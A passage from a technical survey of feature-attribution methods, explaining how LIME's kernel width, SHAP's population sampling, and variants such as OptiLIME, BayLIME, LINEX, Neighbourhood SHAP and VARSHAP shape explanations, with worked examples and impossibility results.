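The square root keeps the weights comparable as features are added. With the default bandwidth, the weight is $\exp(-0.89\,k/d)$, which depends only on $k/d$, the share of features that changed bins. An artificial input that matches the explained one on no feature still has a weight of 0.41, against 1 for one that matches on every feature. The weighting raises the chance that any given feature lies in the explained input's bin from 25% to 26.7% with ten features, and to 25.8% with 20.

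Users can also switch the binning off. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) describes this variant, which draws each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's standard deviation in the training data, centred on either the explained input or the average of the data. Multiplying this distribution by the Gaussian weights gives another Gaussian, which is the effective window. With ten features and the default kernel width, the window's standard deviation is 92% of that of the data. If the draws are centred on the average, the window's centre lies only 15% of the way from the average to the explained input. With more features, the window resembles the whole dataset even more closely.

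### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, without the ridge penalty, the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of draws grows. Their formula for feature $j$ can be rearranged as

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\nu[f \mid j \text{ in its own bin}] - \mathbb{E}_\nu[f \mid j \text{ in another bin}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the weighted average over artificial inputs and "own bin" means the explained input's bin. The weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the features stay independent after weighting. For independent inputs that are 0 or 1, a least-squares coefficient is simply a difference between two averages.

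The kernel width does not affect how feature $j$ itself is treated, because all the other bins receive the same weight. It affects only where the remaining features lie. With $p$ bins, each of them is in its own bin with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + (p-1)\,e^{-1/2\nu^2}},$$

which rises from $1/p$ for a very large width to 1 for a very small one.

The width has an effect only through interactions between features. In an additive model, the other features contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel, so the width has no effect, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out for linear models.

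For very large widths, all weights approach 1. The coefficient for feature $j$ becomes the average output when that feature is in the explained instance's bin minus the average when it is in any other bin, while the other features range over all their bins. This compares outputs across the whole dataset, and increasing the width further has almost no effect.

For very small widths, the ridge penalty makes all coefficients go to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg also write that the coefficients vanish, but their formula does not imply this. As $q$ approaches 1, it gives the effect of moving feature $j$ to another bin while every other feature stays in place, which is usually not zero. Shrinking the width shrinks the weights of all inputs that changed bins, so errors on those inputs add less to the loss, but the penalty on the coefficients stays the same. Eventually the loss is lowest when the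 coefficients are almost zero and the constant term fits the inputs that stayed in their bins. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, show the same distortion by fitting a one-feature model with and without the penalty, and argue for dropping it. A penalty helps when data are noisy, but here the outputs come straight from the model.

A coefficient can change sign between these extremes. Suppose debt matters less than in the original loan model, and the score is $3x_1 - 0.5x_2 + x_1x_2$. More debt then lowers the score of an applicant with average income but raises the score of an applicant with income 1. The table gives LIME's coefficient for debt, assuming that the draws in each bin have the same average as the applicants in that bin.

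| Kernel width | Debt coefficient, no penalty | Debt coefficient, default penalty and 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 1.06 (default) | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.31 | less than 0.01 |

With a large width, LIME averages over applicants of all incomes, for whom debt is harmful on balance, while a small width restricts the average to the top quarter of incomes, where debt helps. At the default width, the coefficient for debt still has the same sign as it would for the average applicant.

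Garreau and von Luxburg also saw a sign change in practice when they varied the width for a kernel regression model trained on wine data. They recommend large widths, which avoid both the sign changes and the vanishing coefficients, but the resulting explanation is no longer local.

The bins can also make a feature's coefficient zero at any bandwidth. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient is the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average value in the bin containing the explained point and its average over the other bins. If that bin is in the middle of a symmetric range, the difference is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained one prediction of a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. All ten LIME coefficients were clearly nonzero with four bins but close to zero with five.

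### Tests on fitted models

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, also saw the coefficients vanish when they explained a random forest trained on a different wine dataset, with 13 features. They had switched the binning off, and at a kernel width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. They give 0.75 as the default, so their widths probably leave out the factor $\sqrt{d}$. Even if 0.1 stands for $0.1\sqrt{13}$, a typical draw has a weight of about $e^{-50}$, so almost all the weight falls on the explained input, and one point cannot determine 13 slopes.

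With binning, useful points are similarly scarce. The small-width limit depends on inputs in which only one feature may have changed bins. With ten features and four bins each, the other nine all stay in their original bins about once in 260,000 draws, and the software makes 5,000.

A simulation with only three features avoids this shortage. In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) drew 400 cases with features $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome was 1 if both $v_1$ and $v_2$ exceeded −1/3, and 0 otherwise. When $v_2$ is below −1/3, changing $v_1$ does not change the outcome, so we might expect a local explanation of the model to give $v_1$ a score of zero. They trained a random forest and explained it with LIME, using ten bins. At the default width, the scores for $v_1$ in this region averaged 41% of the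 largest score.

The 2026 version of the paper repeats the test with kernel widths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 times the median distance between cases. In the plots, the smaller widths separate the two regions more clearly, as the closed formula predicts. For a model that reproduces the rule exactly and an input with $v_1$ well above the threshold, a very large width gives $v_1$ a coefficient of 0.25 regardless of $v_2$. A very small width gives 0.37 if $v_2$ is well above the threshold and 0 if it is well below. Bladen and colleagues could tell which width worked best because they had written the rule.

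With real data, there is no such rule to check the explanations against. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit data, which describe 1,000 borrowers by 20 features, and explained its predictions for the rest. When they halved LIME's kernel width from the median distance between borrowers, 20% of its coefficients changed sign.

This result may mostly reflect noise rather than the change in width. For 20 independent features measured in standard deviations, the two widths would be about 6.3 and 3.2, and the software's default is 3.4. With the default bins, changing from one width to the other only moves $q$ from 25.2% to 25.9%, so the two windows are nearly the same. Coefficients close to zero can change sign between any two runs because the draws are random. Amoukou and Brunel don't report how often signs change between two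 runs at the same width, so we can't tell how much of the 20% is due to the width.

### Drawing the points at the chosen width

Gaudel and colleagues' fix, s-LIME, draws the points at the scale of the window and weights them equally. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise to the explained input, as in the Gaussian windows of the previous section. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient instead of zero. For images and time series, s-LIME fades segments partly towards a blank baseline instead of switching them off completely. This has no obvious equivalent for text, since a word cannot be partly present.

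s-LIME, the repaired version of LIME, was compared with LIME on models whose important features were known. For a logistic regression trained on the Compas criminal-justice data, s-LIME found all of the important features and LIME found 52%. On diabetes data, s-LIME found 100% and LIME found 88%. For decision trees, the two methods performed about equally well.

s-LIME is less useful for decision trees and random forests, because their output is constant between thresholds. A narrow enough window contains no change, so s-LIME correctly returns zeros. The user then has to widen the window until it crosses some thresholds, and the result depends on which ones. Even for smooth models, the user has to choose the width. For a neural network that classified the brightness curves of stars, the best-fitting widths for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

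### Choosing the width by fit and repeatability

OptiLIME automatically chooses a kernel width for each input being explained. Visani and colleagues measure fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for, and repeatability by how well the coefficients agree between runs. In a one-feature example without the penalty, fit fell and repeatability rose as the width grew. The user therefore sets a minimum fit, and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that achieves it.

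They applied it to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 features, trained on health records of 14,407 Americans. With a required $R^2$ of 0.9, an extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. The search took about two minutes per person. It chose a larger width for the 65-year-old, which may account for part of the difference between the two figures.

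The method relies on fit falling steadily as the window widens, which does not always happen. Gaudel and colleagues found exceptions on the wine data, and the cubic $x^3 - 3x$ from the previous section is another. In a Gaussian window centred at 0, the $R^2$ of its linear fit falls from 1 to 0 as the standard deviation grows to 1, then rises towards 0.6. The $R^2$ is 0.45 at standard deviations of 0.76 and 1.96, where the slopes are −1.3 and 8.5. A user who asked for an $R^2$ of 0.45 would get the wider window, with the slope of 8.5.

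The trade-off with repeatability also comes partly from how LIME samples. When the points are spread over the whole range and there are many features, a narrow window leaves few points with any weight. Agarwal and colleagues drew their points inside the window and needed fewer points when the window was narrow.

### Adding prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, make LIME less sensitive to the width by combining its coefficients with a prior estimate. With one feature and equal weights, the result is

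$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + N}\,\mu_0 + \frac{N}{\lambda + N}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the usual weighted fit, $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior and $N$ is the effective amount of new data. If $\lambda$ and $N$ are equal, a change in $\hat\beta$ has only half its former effect. Narrowing the window also lowers $N$, so very small widths return the prior. LIME's ridge penalty is the special case in which the prior is zero.

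To test this, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and, for each pair, divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width. Informative priors reduced this ratio considerably. However, the formula guarantees such a reduction for any strong enough prior, even a wrong one, and Zhao and colleagues warn of explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". The priors in this test were averages of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. Those explanations also required a kernel width, so the priors depended on the same choice whose influence they were meant to reduce.

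A prior from an independent source can add information. In another test, Zhao and colleagues explained two image classifiers that had been trained to respond to a hidden trigger. The prior came from a tool that searches for such triggers. The true trigger was known, so the explanations could be checked against it. The overlap between the highlighted area and the trigger rose modestly, from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one classifier, and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other.

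### Requiring agreement between samples

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) propose LINEX in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. The method fits a linear model across several "environments", or sets of points around the explained input, and keeps only the effects on which they agree. LINEX assigns each environment one part of every coefficient and adjusts that part, within fixed limits, to improve the fit in that environment. It stops when no environment's fit can be improved by changing its part alone. For two environments and independent features, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, if the limits are loose enough, a feature's coefficient is zero when the two separate fits give it opposite signs, and otherwise equals whichever of the two fitted coefficients is smaller in absolute value.

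This rule would be a cautious answer to the bandwidth problem if it were applied to windows of different widths. For the cubic at 0, windows with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 give slopes of −2.25 and 9, so the rule would return zero. That result would discourage the user from relying on either slope, but it would also hide that the function is steep in both windows.

But LINEX doesn't compare widths, because Dhurandhar and colleagues create the environments by resampling one set of points, all from the same window. For the cubic, both environments would give about −2.25 in the narrow window or about 9 in the wide one, and LINEX could return either value. It mainly removes disagreement caused by the random choice of points. On the iris flower data, averaged over five kernel widths, the typical difference between the coefficients of neighbouring flowers fell from 0.319 with LIME to 0.044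 with LINEX, while the error in predicting the model's output stayed about the same.

### Fit, stability and the user's question

The rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ from the previous section shows why neither fit nor stability can identify the right width. At 0, a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a slope of 5.99, and one with a standard deviation of 1 gives a slope of 1. Both fits have an $R^2$ above 0.99, and with 5,000 draws inside the window the slopes barely change from run to run. Which slope is useful depends on how large a change in $x$ the user has in mind.

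Gaudel and colleagues found evidence for choosing the width by fit. In their experiments, the widths with the highest $R^2$ were also the ones at which the explanations best recovered the features the model used. But their clearest successes were with logistic regressions, which use the same features in the same direction everywhere. For such a model, a better fit brings the explanation closer to the one correct answer. When the answer changes with the width, as it does for the cubic, their test cannot show which width to prefer.

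Stadler and colleagues describe the choice of width as still under discussion in 2025, and their method aims to reduce the number of model evaluations. Bladen and colleagues also report that there is no widely accepted criterion for tuning LIME when the true structure is unknown.

The question being asked can narrow the choice of width. A loan applicant who could pay off a tenth of a standard deviation of debt needs a window of roughly that size around their own case. A bank that wants to know why this applicant scored differently from most others needs a comparison with the whole population. Once the width is chosen this way, $R^2$ is useful for checking the linear fit. A low value means that no linear model describes the black box well over that range, and narrowing the window until the fit improves would answer a different question.

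## Why SHAP values depend on the model far from the explained input

By default, SHAP fills in missing features with values from the whole population, and it has no bandwidth setting to restrict sampling to the area near the explained input. Its scores can therefore depend on parts of the model that play no role in the prediction.

### A model with two regimes

Amoukou and Brunel show this with a model that switches between two linear rules. A smaller version has three independent features, $x_1$, $x_3$ and $z$, all with mean zero, where $z$ is negative half the time:

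$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } z < 0,\\ x_3 & \text{if } z > 0.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the explained input has a negative $z$. The output is then $x_1$, and the gradient for $x_3$ is 0. Even a very large change in $x_3$ has no effect as long as $z$ stays negative, yet the Shapley value of $x_3$ is $x_3/4$.

The score comes from the coalitions that leave out $z$. In those coalitions, half of the values drawn for $z$ are positive, and for those draws the model's output depends on $x_3$.

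| Features already kept | Value without $x_3$ | Value with $x_3$ | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $x_3/2$ | $x_3/2$ | 1/3 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1/2$ | $x_1/2 + x_3/2$ | $x_3/2$ | 1/6 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| $x_1$ and $z$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1/3 |

The first two rows have a total weight of one half, so the score for $x_3$ is $x_3/4$. The same calculation gives $3x_1/4$ for $x_1$ and $(x_1 - x_3)/4$ for $z$. At $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_3 = 2$ and $z = -1$, the output is 0.5 and the scores are 0.375 for $x_1$, 0.5 for $x_3$ and −0.375 for $z$. The largest score goes to $x_3$, the only feature that the model does not use at this input. These scores are exact, so more draws would not change them. Conditional sampling would give the same scores because the features are independent.

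The scores also don't depend on how close the input is to the switch, so $z = -0.01$ and $z = -3$ give the same result. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a model that returns $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. When the explained input has $x_2 = 2$ and both features follow a standard normal distribution, the SHAP score of $x_1$ is 3.75 for every positive $x_1$ and −3.75 for every negative $x_1$. Tabular LIME's scores were also constant on each side of zero.

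A feature that determines the prediction can also have a SHAP score of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models where this happens while other features have nonzero scores. In a small example, a model has two independent binary features, each equal to 1 half the time. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 4 if $x_2 = 0$ and 0 if $x_2 = 1$. At the input (1, 1), changing $x_2$ makes no difference to the output, but the SHAP scores are 0 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$.

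### The theorem for piecewise linear models

Amoukou and Brunel's 2026 theorem covers any model that divides the input space into boxes and applies a separate linear function in each. Box $k$ restricts each feature $l$ to an interval, which may be the whole line, and $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's coefficient there. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature $l$ is a sum of one term per box, including the boxes that do not contain the explained input:

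$$\phi_l^k = \Big(\frac{\mathbb{1}[x_l \text{ in interval}]}{p_{l,k}} - 1\Big)\sum_S w(S)\,v_k(S) \;+\; a_{l,k}\,(x_l - m_{l,k})\sum_S w(S)\,R_k(S).$$

Here $p_{l,k}$ is the probability that feature $l$ falls in its interval for box $k$, and $m_{l,k}$ is the feature's average within that interval. The sums run over sets $S$ of the other features, with the usual Shapley weights $w(S)$. The function $v_k$ is the value function of a model that equals $f$ inside box $k$ and 0 outside it. $R_k(S)$ is zero if $x_l$ or any kept feature lies outside its interval for the box. Otherwise, it is the probability that all the remaining features fall inside their intervals.

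The first part is the feature's effect on which box applies, and the second is its effect within the box. For $x_3$ in the two-regime model, the first part is zero because $x_3$ does not affect the switch, and the second is $x_3/4$.

The formula also shows how much a distant box can matter. Suppose that $m$ features define the box, all of them with values that exclude the explained input, and that a fraction $p$ of the data lies inside. A feature that only has a coefficient there contributes in the orders where it arrives before all $m$ of them, so its score is

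$$\frac{p}{m+1}\,a_{l,k}\,(x_l - m_{l,k}).$$

A single switch that sends 1% of the data to another rule therefore adds to the feature's SHAP value only 0.5% of what the feature would contribute under that rule. The effect is large when the other rule applies to much of the data or has very large coefficients.

Amoukou and Brunel write that a feature can receive a score even when it is both locally and "globally irrelevant". They use "globally irrelevant" to mean only that the feature does not help to define the boxes, so the term applies to $x_3$ even though $x_3$ determines the output for half of all inputs. A feature that the model uses nowhere defines no box and has a coefficient of zero in every box, so both parts of the formula are zero, and so is its score. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that such a feature scores zero for any model and any fixed distribution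 of fill-in values. Their result covers marginal sampling, even when features are correlated, but not conditional sampling.

Amoukou and Brunel also tested how often this problem makes explanations pick the wrong features. Their model used two features in each regime, all spread evenly between −1 and 1. They left out the switch and checked whether the two features with the largest scores were the two in use. SHAP was right for 41% of the features and LIME for 53%. According to the theorem, exact SHAP scores multiply the features in use by 3/4 and the others by 1/4, which would put the right features in the top two about 80% of the time. Sampling from the other regime can therefore explain only part of the reported error, and the rest probably comes from how the experiment estimated or ranked the scores.

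### Is SHAP a local approximation?

Han and colleagues include KernelSHAP, the regression method for estimating Shapley values, in their framework of local function approximation. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) write in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values do not perform any local function approximation. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different spaces.

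KernelSHAP fits a linear function to a row of on/off switches, one per feature. It chooses the scores $\phi_j$ to minimize

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Big]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite when all switches are on or all are off, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. Han and colleagues' framework uses this approximation. A feature keeps its value in the explained input when its switch is on and takes a replacement value when it is off. The replacement is zero in their version and a draw from the population in marginal SHAP, so switching off a feature can move it across its whole range.

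Kernel SHAP's weights do not favour cases close to the explained input, even when closeness is measured by the number of features kept. With ten features, a set that keeps one feature has the same weight as a set that keeps nine. LIME's weights, by contrast, decrease as fewer features are kept.

Han and colleagues require a true function approximation to take the same inputs as the model, and they note that LIME's switches fail this condition for numerical data. KernelSHAP's linear function also fails it, because one can't enter a slightly higher income into it. The condition holds if the model's original inputs are already switches, such as the presence or absence of words.

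With one feature, the Shapley value is $f(x)$ minus the average output. For $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ and a standard normal feature, the Shapley value at 0 is 0, although the gradient there is 6. Changing the slope in a tiny neighbourhood of 0 without changing $f(0)$ would leave the Shapley value almost unchanged. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the explained point and not on its neighbourhood.

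They also prove that if the model is additive, marginal Shapley values recover each feature's own curve exactly, up to a constant, however nonlinear the curves are and however strongly the features depend on each other. When they trained an additive model on travel data, the KernelSHAP scores for one feature lay almost exactly on its jagged curve, which a straight-line fit could not reproduce.

Part of the disagreement is about what "local" means. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) finds general agreement that a simple substitute model should match the black box near the explained input, but no consensus on what matching it there means.

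### The impossibility theorems

If SHAP does not approximate the model near the input, can its scores still answer questions about what happens there? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that in general they can't. Their theorems cover every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline distribution.
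- Linearity: in an additive model, each feature's score is the one it would have if its own term were the whole model.

Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Conditional SHAP lacks the second when features are correlated.

The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to $\delta$, and has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by the probability of recognizing each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that show it. They prove that the two probabilities add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also reaches.

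The theorem covers any question that requires telling two such behaviours apart. Bilodeau and colleagues work out three cases:

- whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature;
- whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which matters to someone seeking a better decision;
- whether the model ignores a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

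This result requires that the feature can vary continuously around the explained input and that the baseline sometimes places it outside the user's interval. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not. For linear models, the scores reveal the direction of an effect once the user takes the baseline into account.

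The proof changes the model outside the interval to give the score any desired value. For example, suppose a single feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the explained value is 0.1, and the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The model $f(x) = x$ has an average of 0, so its score is 0.1. A second model equals $-x$ up to 0.3 and then falls more steeply, with a slope of −2.63. Its output at 0.1 is −0.1 and its average is −0.2, so its score is also 0.1. The score therefore can't distinguish a model that rises everywhere from one that falls everywhere. With more features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to this case.

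Making the interval smaller does not help complete and linear methods. Bilodeau and colleagues show that these methods still do no better than chance at separating sensitive from insensitive models, even when the interval is small enough for the gradient to separate them correctly. For larger intervals, the gradient can fail as well.

A worst-case theorem does not show whether scores are informative for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also bound the average error for a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The explained input is 1. If the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of draws of $a$.

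They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For ground truth, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all tests, both for choosing a direction and for detecting sensitivity. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant beyond contrived models. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME with a narrow Gaussian window did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance, so sampling near the input is not enough by itself.

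Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. If a model's output never changes faster than its input, five evenly spaced evaluations are enough to tell whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 leaves the output unchanged or changes it by 0.01 or more at some point. They estimate that ten features that may vary together require about 20,000 evaluations, so the direct approach takes a lot of computation for large groups of features.

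### Shapley values with nearby samples

A method can also keep the Shapley formula and replace the population with a neighbourhood. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' Neighbourhood SHAP gives each draw a weight that falls with its distance from the explained input. Changing the neighbourhood's width changes only the weights, so it requires no new model evaluations. If the model's output at the explained input is lower than at nearby points but above the population average, the ordinary SHAP values add up to a positive number and the Neighbourhood SHAP values to a negative one.

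The scores now depend on a bandwidth. For a coefficient $w$, independent standard normal features and weights $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, the score is

$$w\,x\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+2}.$$

With $w = 3$ and $x = 1$, the score is 3 for a very wide window, 1 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.015 for $\sigma = 0.1$. It approaches 0 as the window narrows because the replacement values approach the original ones. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of widths and using them alongside ordinary SHAP.

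Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, change the value function as well as the samples. VARSHAP keeps the features in $S$ fixed and adds independent Gaussian noise to the others, centred on the explained input. The variance of the noise is $\alpha$ times the feature's variance in the training data. The value function is the variance of the output,

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

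and the score of a feature is its Shapley value in this game. A feature is important if fixing it removes much of the local variation. The total is the negative of the variance with every feature free to move.

In the two-regime model with a standard normal $z$ and an explained value of $z = -1$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves $z$ across the switch in about one of every 2,300 draws, so the score for $x_3$ is almost zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves $z$ across it in 16% of draws, and the other regime affects the scores again.

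Gajewski and colleagues compared VARSHAP with SHAP and LIME in two case studies. In the first, three groups of simulated patients initially followed the rule $Y = X_1 + 0.2X_2$. They then changed the rule for one group to $Y = X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$ and explained the prediction at the centre of another group, where the rule had stayed the same. SHAP's score for $X_2$ went from positive to negative, while VARSHAP and LIME gave similar scores before and after. This happened both for trained networks and for the exact formulas. SHAP's change of sign is a clear failure if the scores should describe local behaviour, but if they should compare the patient with the population, they ought to change because the population's predictions did.

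In the second study, the model was $|X_1 + X_2|$ with an unused third feature. Near the kink at zero, LIME gave the unused feature a substantial share of the total, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none. Gajewski and colleagues attribute this result to LIME's assumption of linearity. Random error is a more likely cause, because LIME draws the features independently, which makes the exact coefficient of an unused feature zero. The error stands out near the kink because the fitted slopes of the other two features are also small there.

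For a linear model, the VARSHAP score is

$$\phi_i = -w_i^2\,\alpha\,\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the feature's variance in the data. For the linear part of the loan model, $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the scores for income and debt are −0.9 and −0.4 with $\alpha = 0.1$, and −9 and −4 with $\alpha = 1$. Both are negative, although income raises the applicant's score and debt lowers it. Squaring the coefficient removes the direction, and this is deliberate: Gajewski and colleagues derive the variance from a set of axioms, one of which requires increases and decreases to count equally. An applicant could not learn from these scores whether to borrow more or less.

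Changing $\alpha$ rescales all scores equally in a linear model, but it can change their order in a nonlinear one. For $x_1 + x_2^2$ at the origin, with features of variance 1, the scores are $-\alpha$ and $-2\alpha^2$. The first feature ranks higher when $\alpha$ is below 0.5, and the second ranks higher when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

Gajewski and colleagues also ranked eight versions of the three methods on digit images, wine quality data and Parkinson's disease data, with three models for each dataset. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better. Faithfulness here measures how well the scores match the changes in the model's output when features are removed. Stability measures how little the scores change between similar inputs, and sparseness measures how much they concentrate on a few features.

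| Method | All measures | Faithfulness correlation | Stability (local Lipschitz) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, width 0.6 | 3.39 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| VARSHAP, width 1.0 | 3.39 | 2.63 | 2.14 | 1.78 |
| VARSHAP, width 0.3 | 3.64 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.00 |
| KernelSHAP, samples from data | 3.74 | 2.13 | 4.14 | 4.11 |
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 4.86 | 5.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| LIME, best overall setting | 5.51 | 6.38 | 7.43 | 7.11 |

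VARSHAP's lead comes from its stability and sparseness. KernelSHAP with samples from the data ranked first on all three standard faithfulness measures, and LIME did best on the versions that use a black baseline. Squaring may account for some of VARSHAP's sparseness, since it turns coefficients of 3 and 2 into scores in the ratio 9 to 4. One of the two best settings, a noise width of 1.0, is hardly local, because the noise is spread as widely as the training data.

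### Comparison with a population

SHAP's dependence on distant inputs is a defect only if the user wants to know how the model behaves near the explained input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which found that people usually explain an event by contrasting it with something else. A rejected applicant who asks for an explanation may well want to know why they were rejected when others were not, and the model may apply a different rule to some of those other applicants.

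Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal SHAP score is the average of scores, each computed by comparing the explained input with one reference input. In the two-regime model, the score of $x_3$ comes entirely from references with a positive $z$. A user who wants a comparison within the explained input's regime can restrict the references to negative $z$, which gives $x_3$ a score of zero.

They argue that the user should choose the reference group to fit the question. For example, to explain why an essay received a B+, one might compare it with essays that received an A−. They applied this to a loan-default model that gave a high-income borrower a risk of 0.28. When the reference group was all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a SHAP value of 0.00. When it was accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the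 values were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest value in both comparisons.

Averaging over the whole population can also hide a strong effect. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had a mean score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet it had the largest score in over 60% of the individual comparisons, and the mean was small because positive and negative scores cancelled out. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the scores or grouping similar references together.

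Even with a well-chosen comparison, a SHAP value does not show what would happen if the feature changed. The loan applicant with income 1 and debt 2 has a marginal SHAP value of −3.25 for debt, but cutting that debt to the population average would raise the applicant's score by only 2, from 1 to 3.

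## How conditional sampling creates interactions in an additive function

In the two-regime model the features were independent, so marginal and conditional sampling gave the same scores. When features are correlated, the two can give different results even for an additive function, and conditional sampling can assign it large interaction terms. Bordt and von Luxburg show this in an appendix with a very simple function.

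### The sum of two correlated features

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution and their correlation is $r$. Among cases that share a value of $x_1$, the other feature averages $r x_1$, and the same holds with the features swapped. Conditional sampling therefore gives

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad v(1) = x_1 + r x_1 = (1+r)x_1, \qquad v(2) = (1+r)x_2, \qquad v(12) = x_1 + x_2.$$

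A feature's main effect is the change in the value function when that feature alone becomes known. Here the main effects are $(1+r)x_1$ and $(1+r)x_2$. The interaction term is what remains of $v(12)$ after subtracting them:

$$I_{12} = (x_1 + x_2) - (1+r)x_1 - (1+r)x_2 = -r(x_1 + x_2).$$

Each feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of the interaction term:

$$\phi_1 = (1+r)x_1 - \tfrac{r}{2}(x_1+x_2) = x_1 + \tfrac{r}{2}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \tfrac{r}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

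Under marginal sampling, the missing feature averages zero regardless of the kept feature's value. The main effects are therefore $x_1$ and $x_2$, the interaction term is zero, and the Shapley values equal the main effects.

For $r = 0.8$ and the input (1, 2), the output is 3. Conditional sampling gives main effects of 1.8 and 3.6 and an interaction of −2.4. The Shapley values are 0.6 and 2.4, compared with 1 and 2 under marginal sampling. The table also includes two more inputs and a second function, $f = x_1$.

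| Function | Input | Main effects, conditional | Interaction, conditional | Shapley values, conditional | Shapley values, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 2) | 1.8 and 3.6 | −2.4 | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1 and 2 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1.8 and 1.8 | −1.6 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, −1) | 1.8 and −1.8 | 0 | 1.8 and −1.8 | 1 and −1 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 2) | 1 and 1.6 | −1.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 and 0 |

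At (1, −1) the interaction is zero, but the conditional scores are still 80% larger than the marginal ones. At (1, 1) the interaction is −1.6 and the scores agree exactly. The formulas for $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ show that conditional sampling moves $r(x_1 - x_2)/2$ from one feature to the other, compared with marginal sampling. This amount depends on the difference between the two values, while the interaction depends on their sum, so the user can't infer from the size of the interaction how far the scores have moved.

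A feature's conditional score also changes when only the other feature changes. Among inputs with $x_1 = 1$, the conditional score of $x_1$ averages 1.08 with a standard deviation of 0.24, although $x_1$ always contributes 1 to the sum.

### A feature that the function ignores

The last row of the table uses $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ expects $x_1$ to be $r x_2$, so $v(2) = r x_2$, while $v(1)$ and $v(12)$ both equal $x_1$. The interaction term is $-r x_2$, and the scores are

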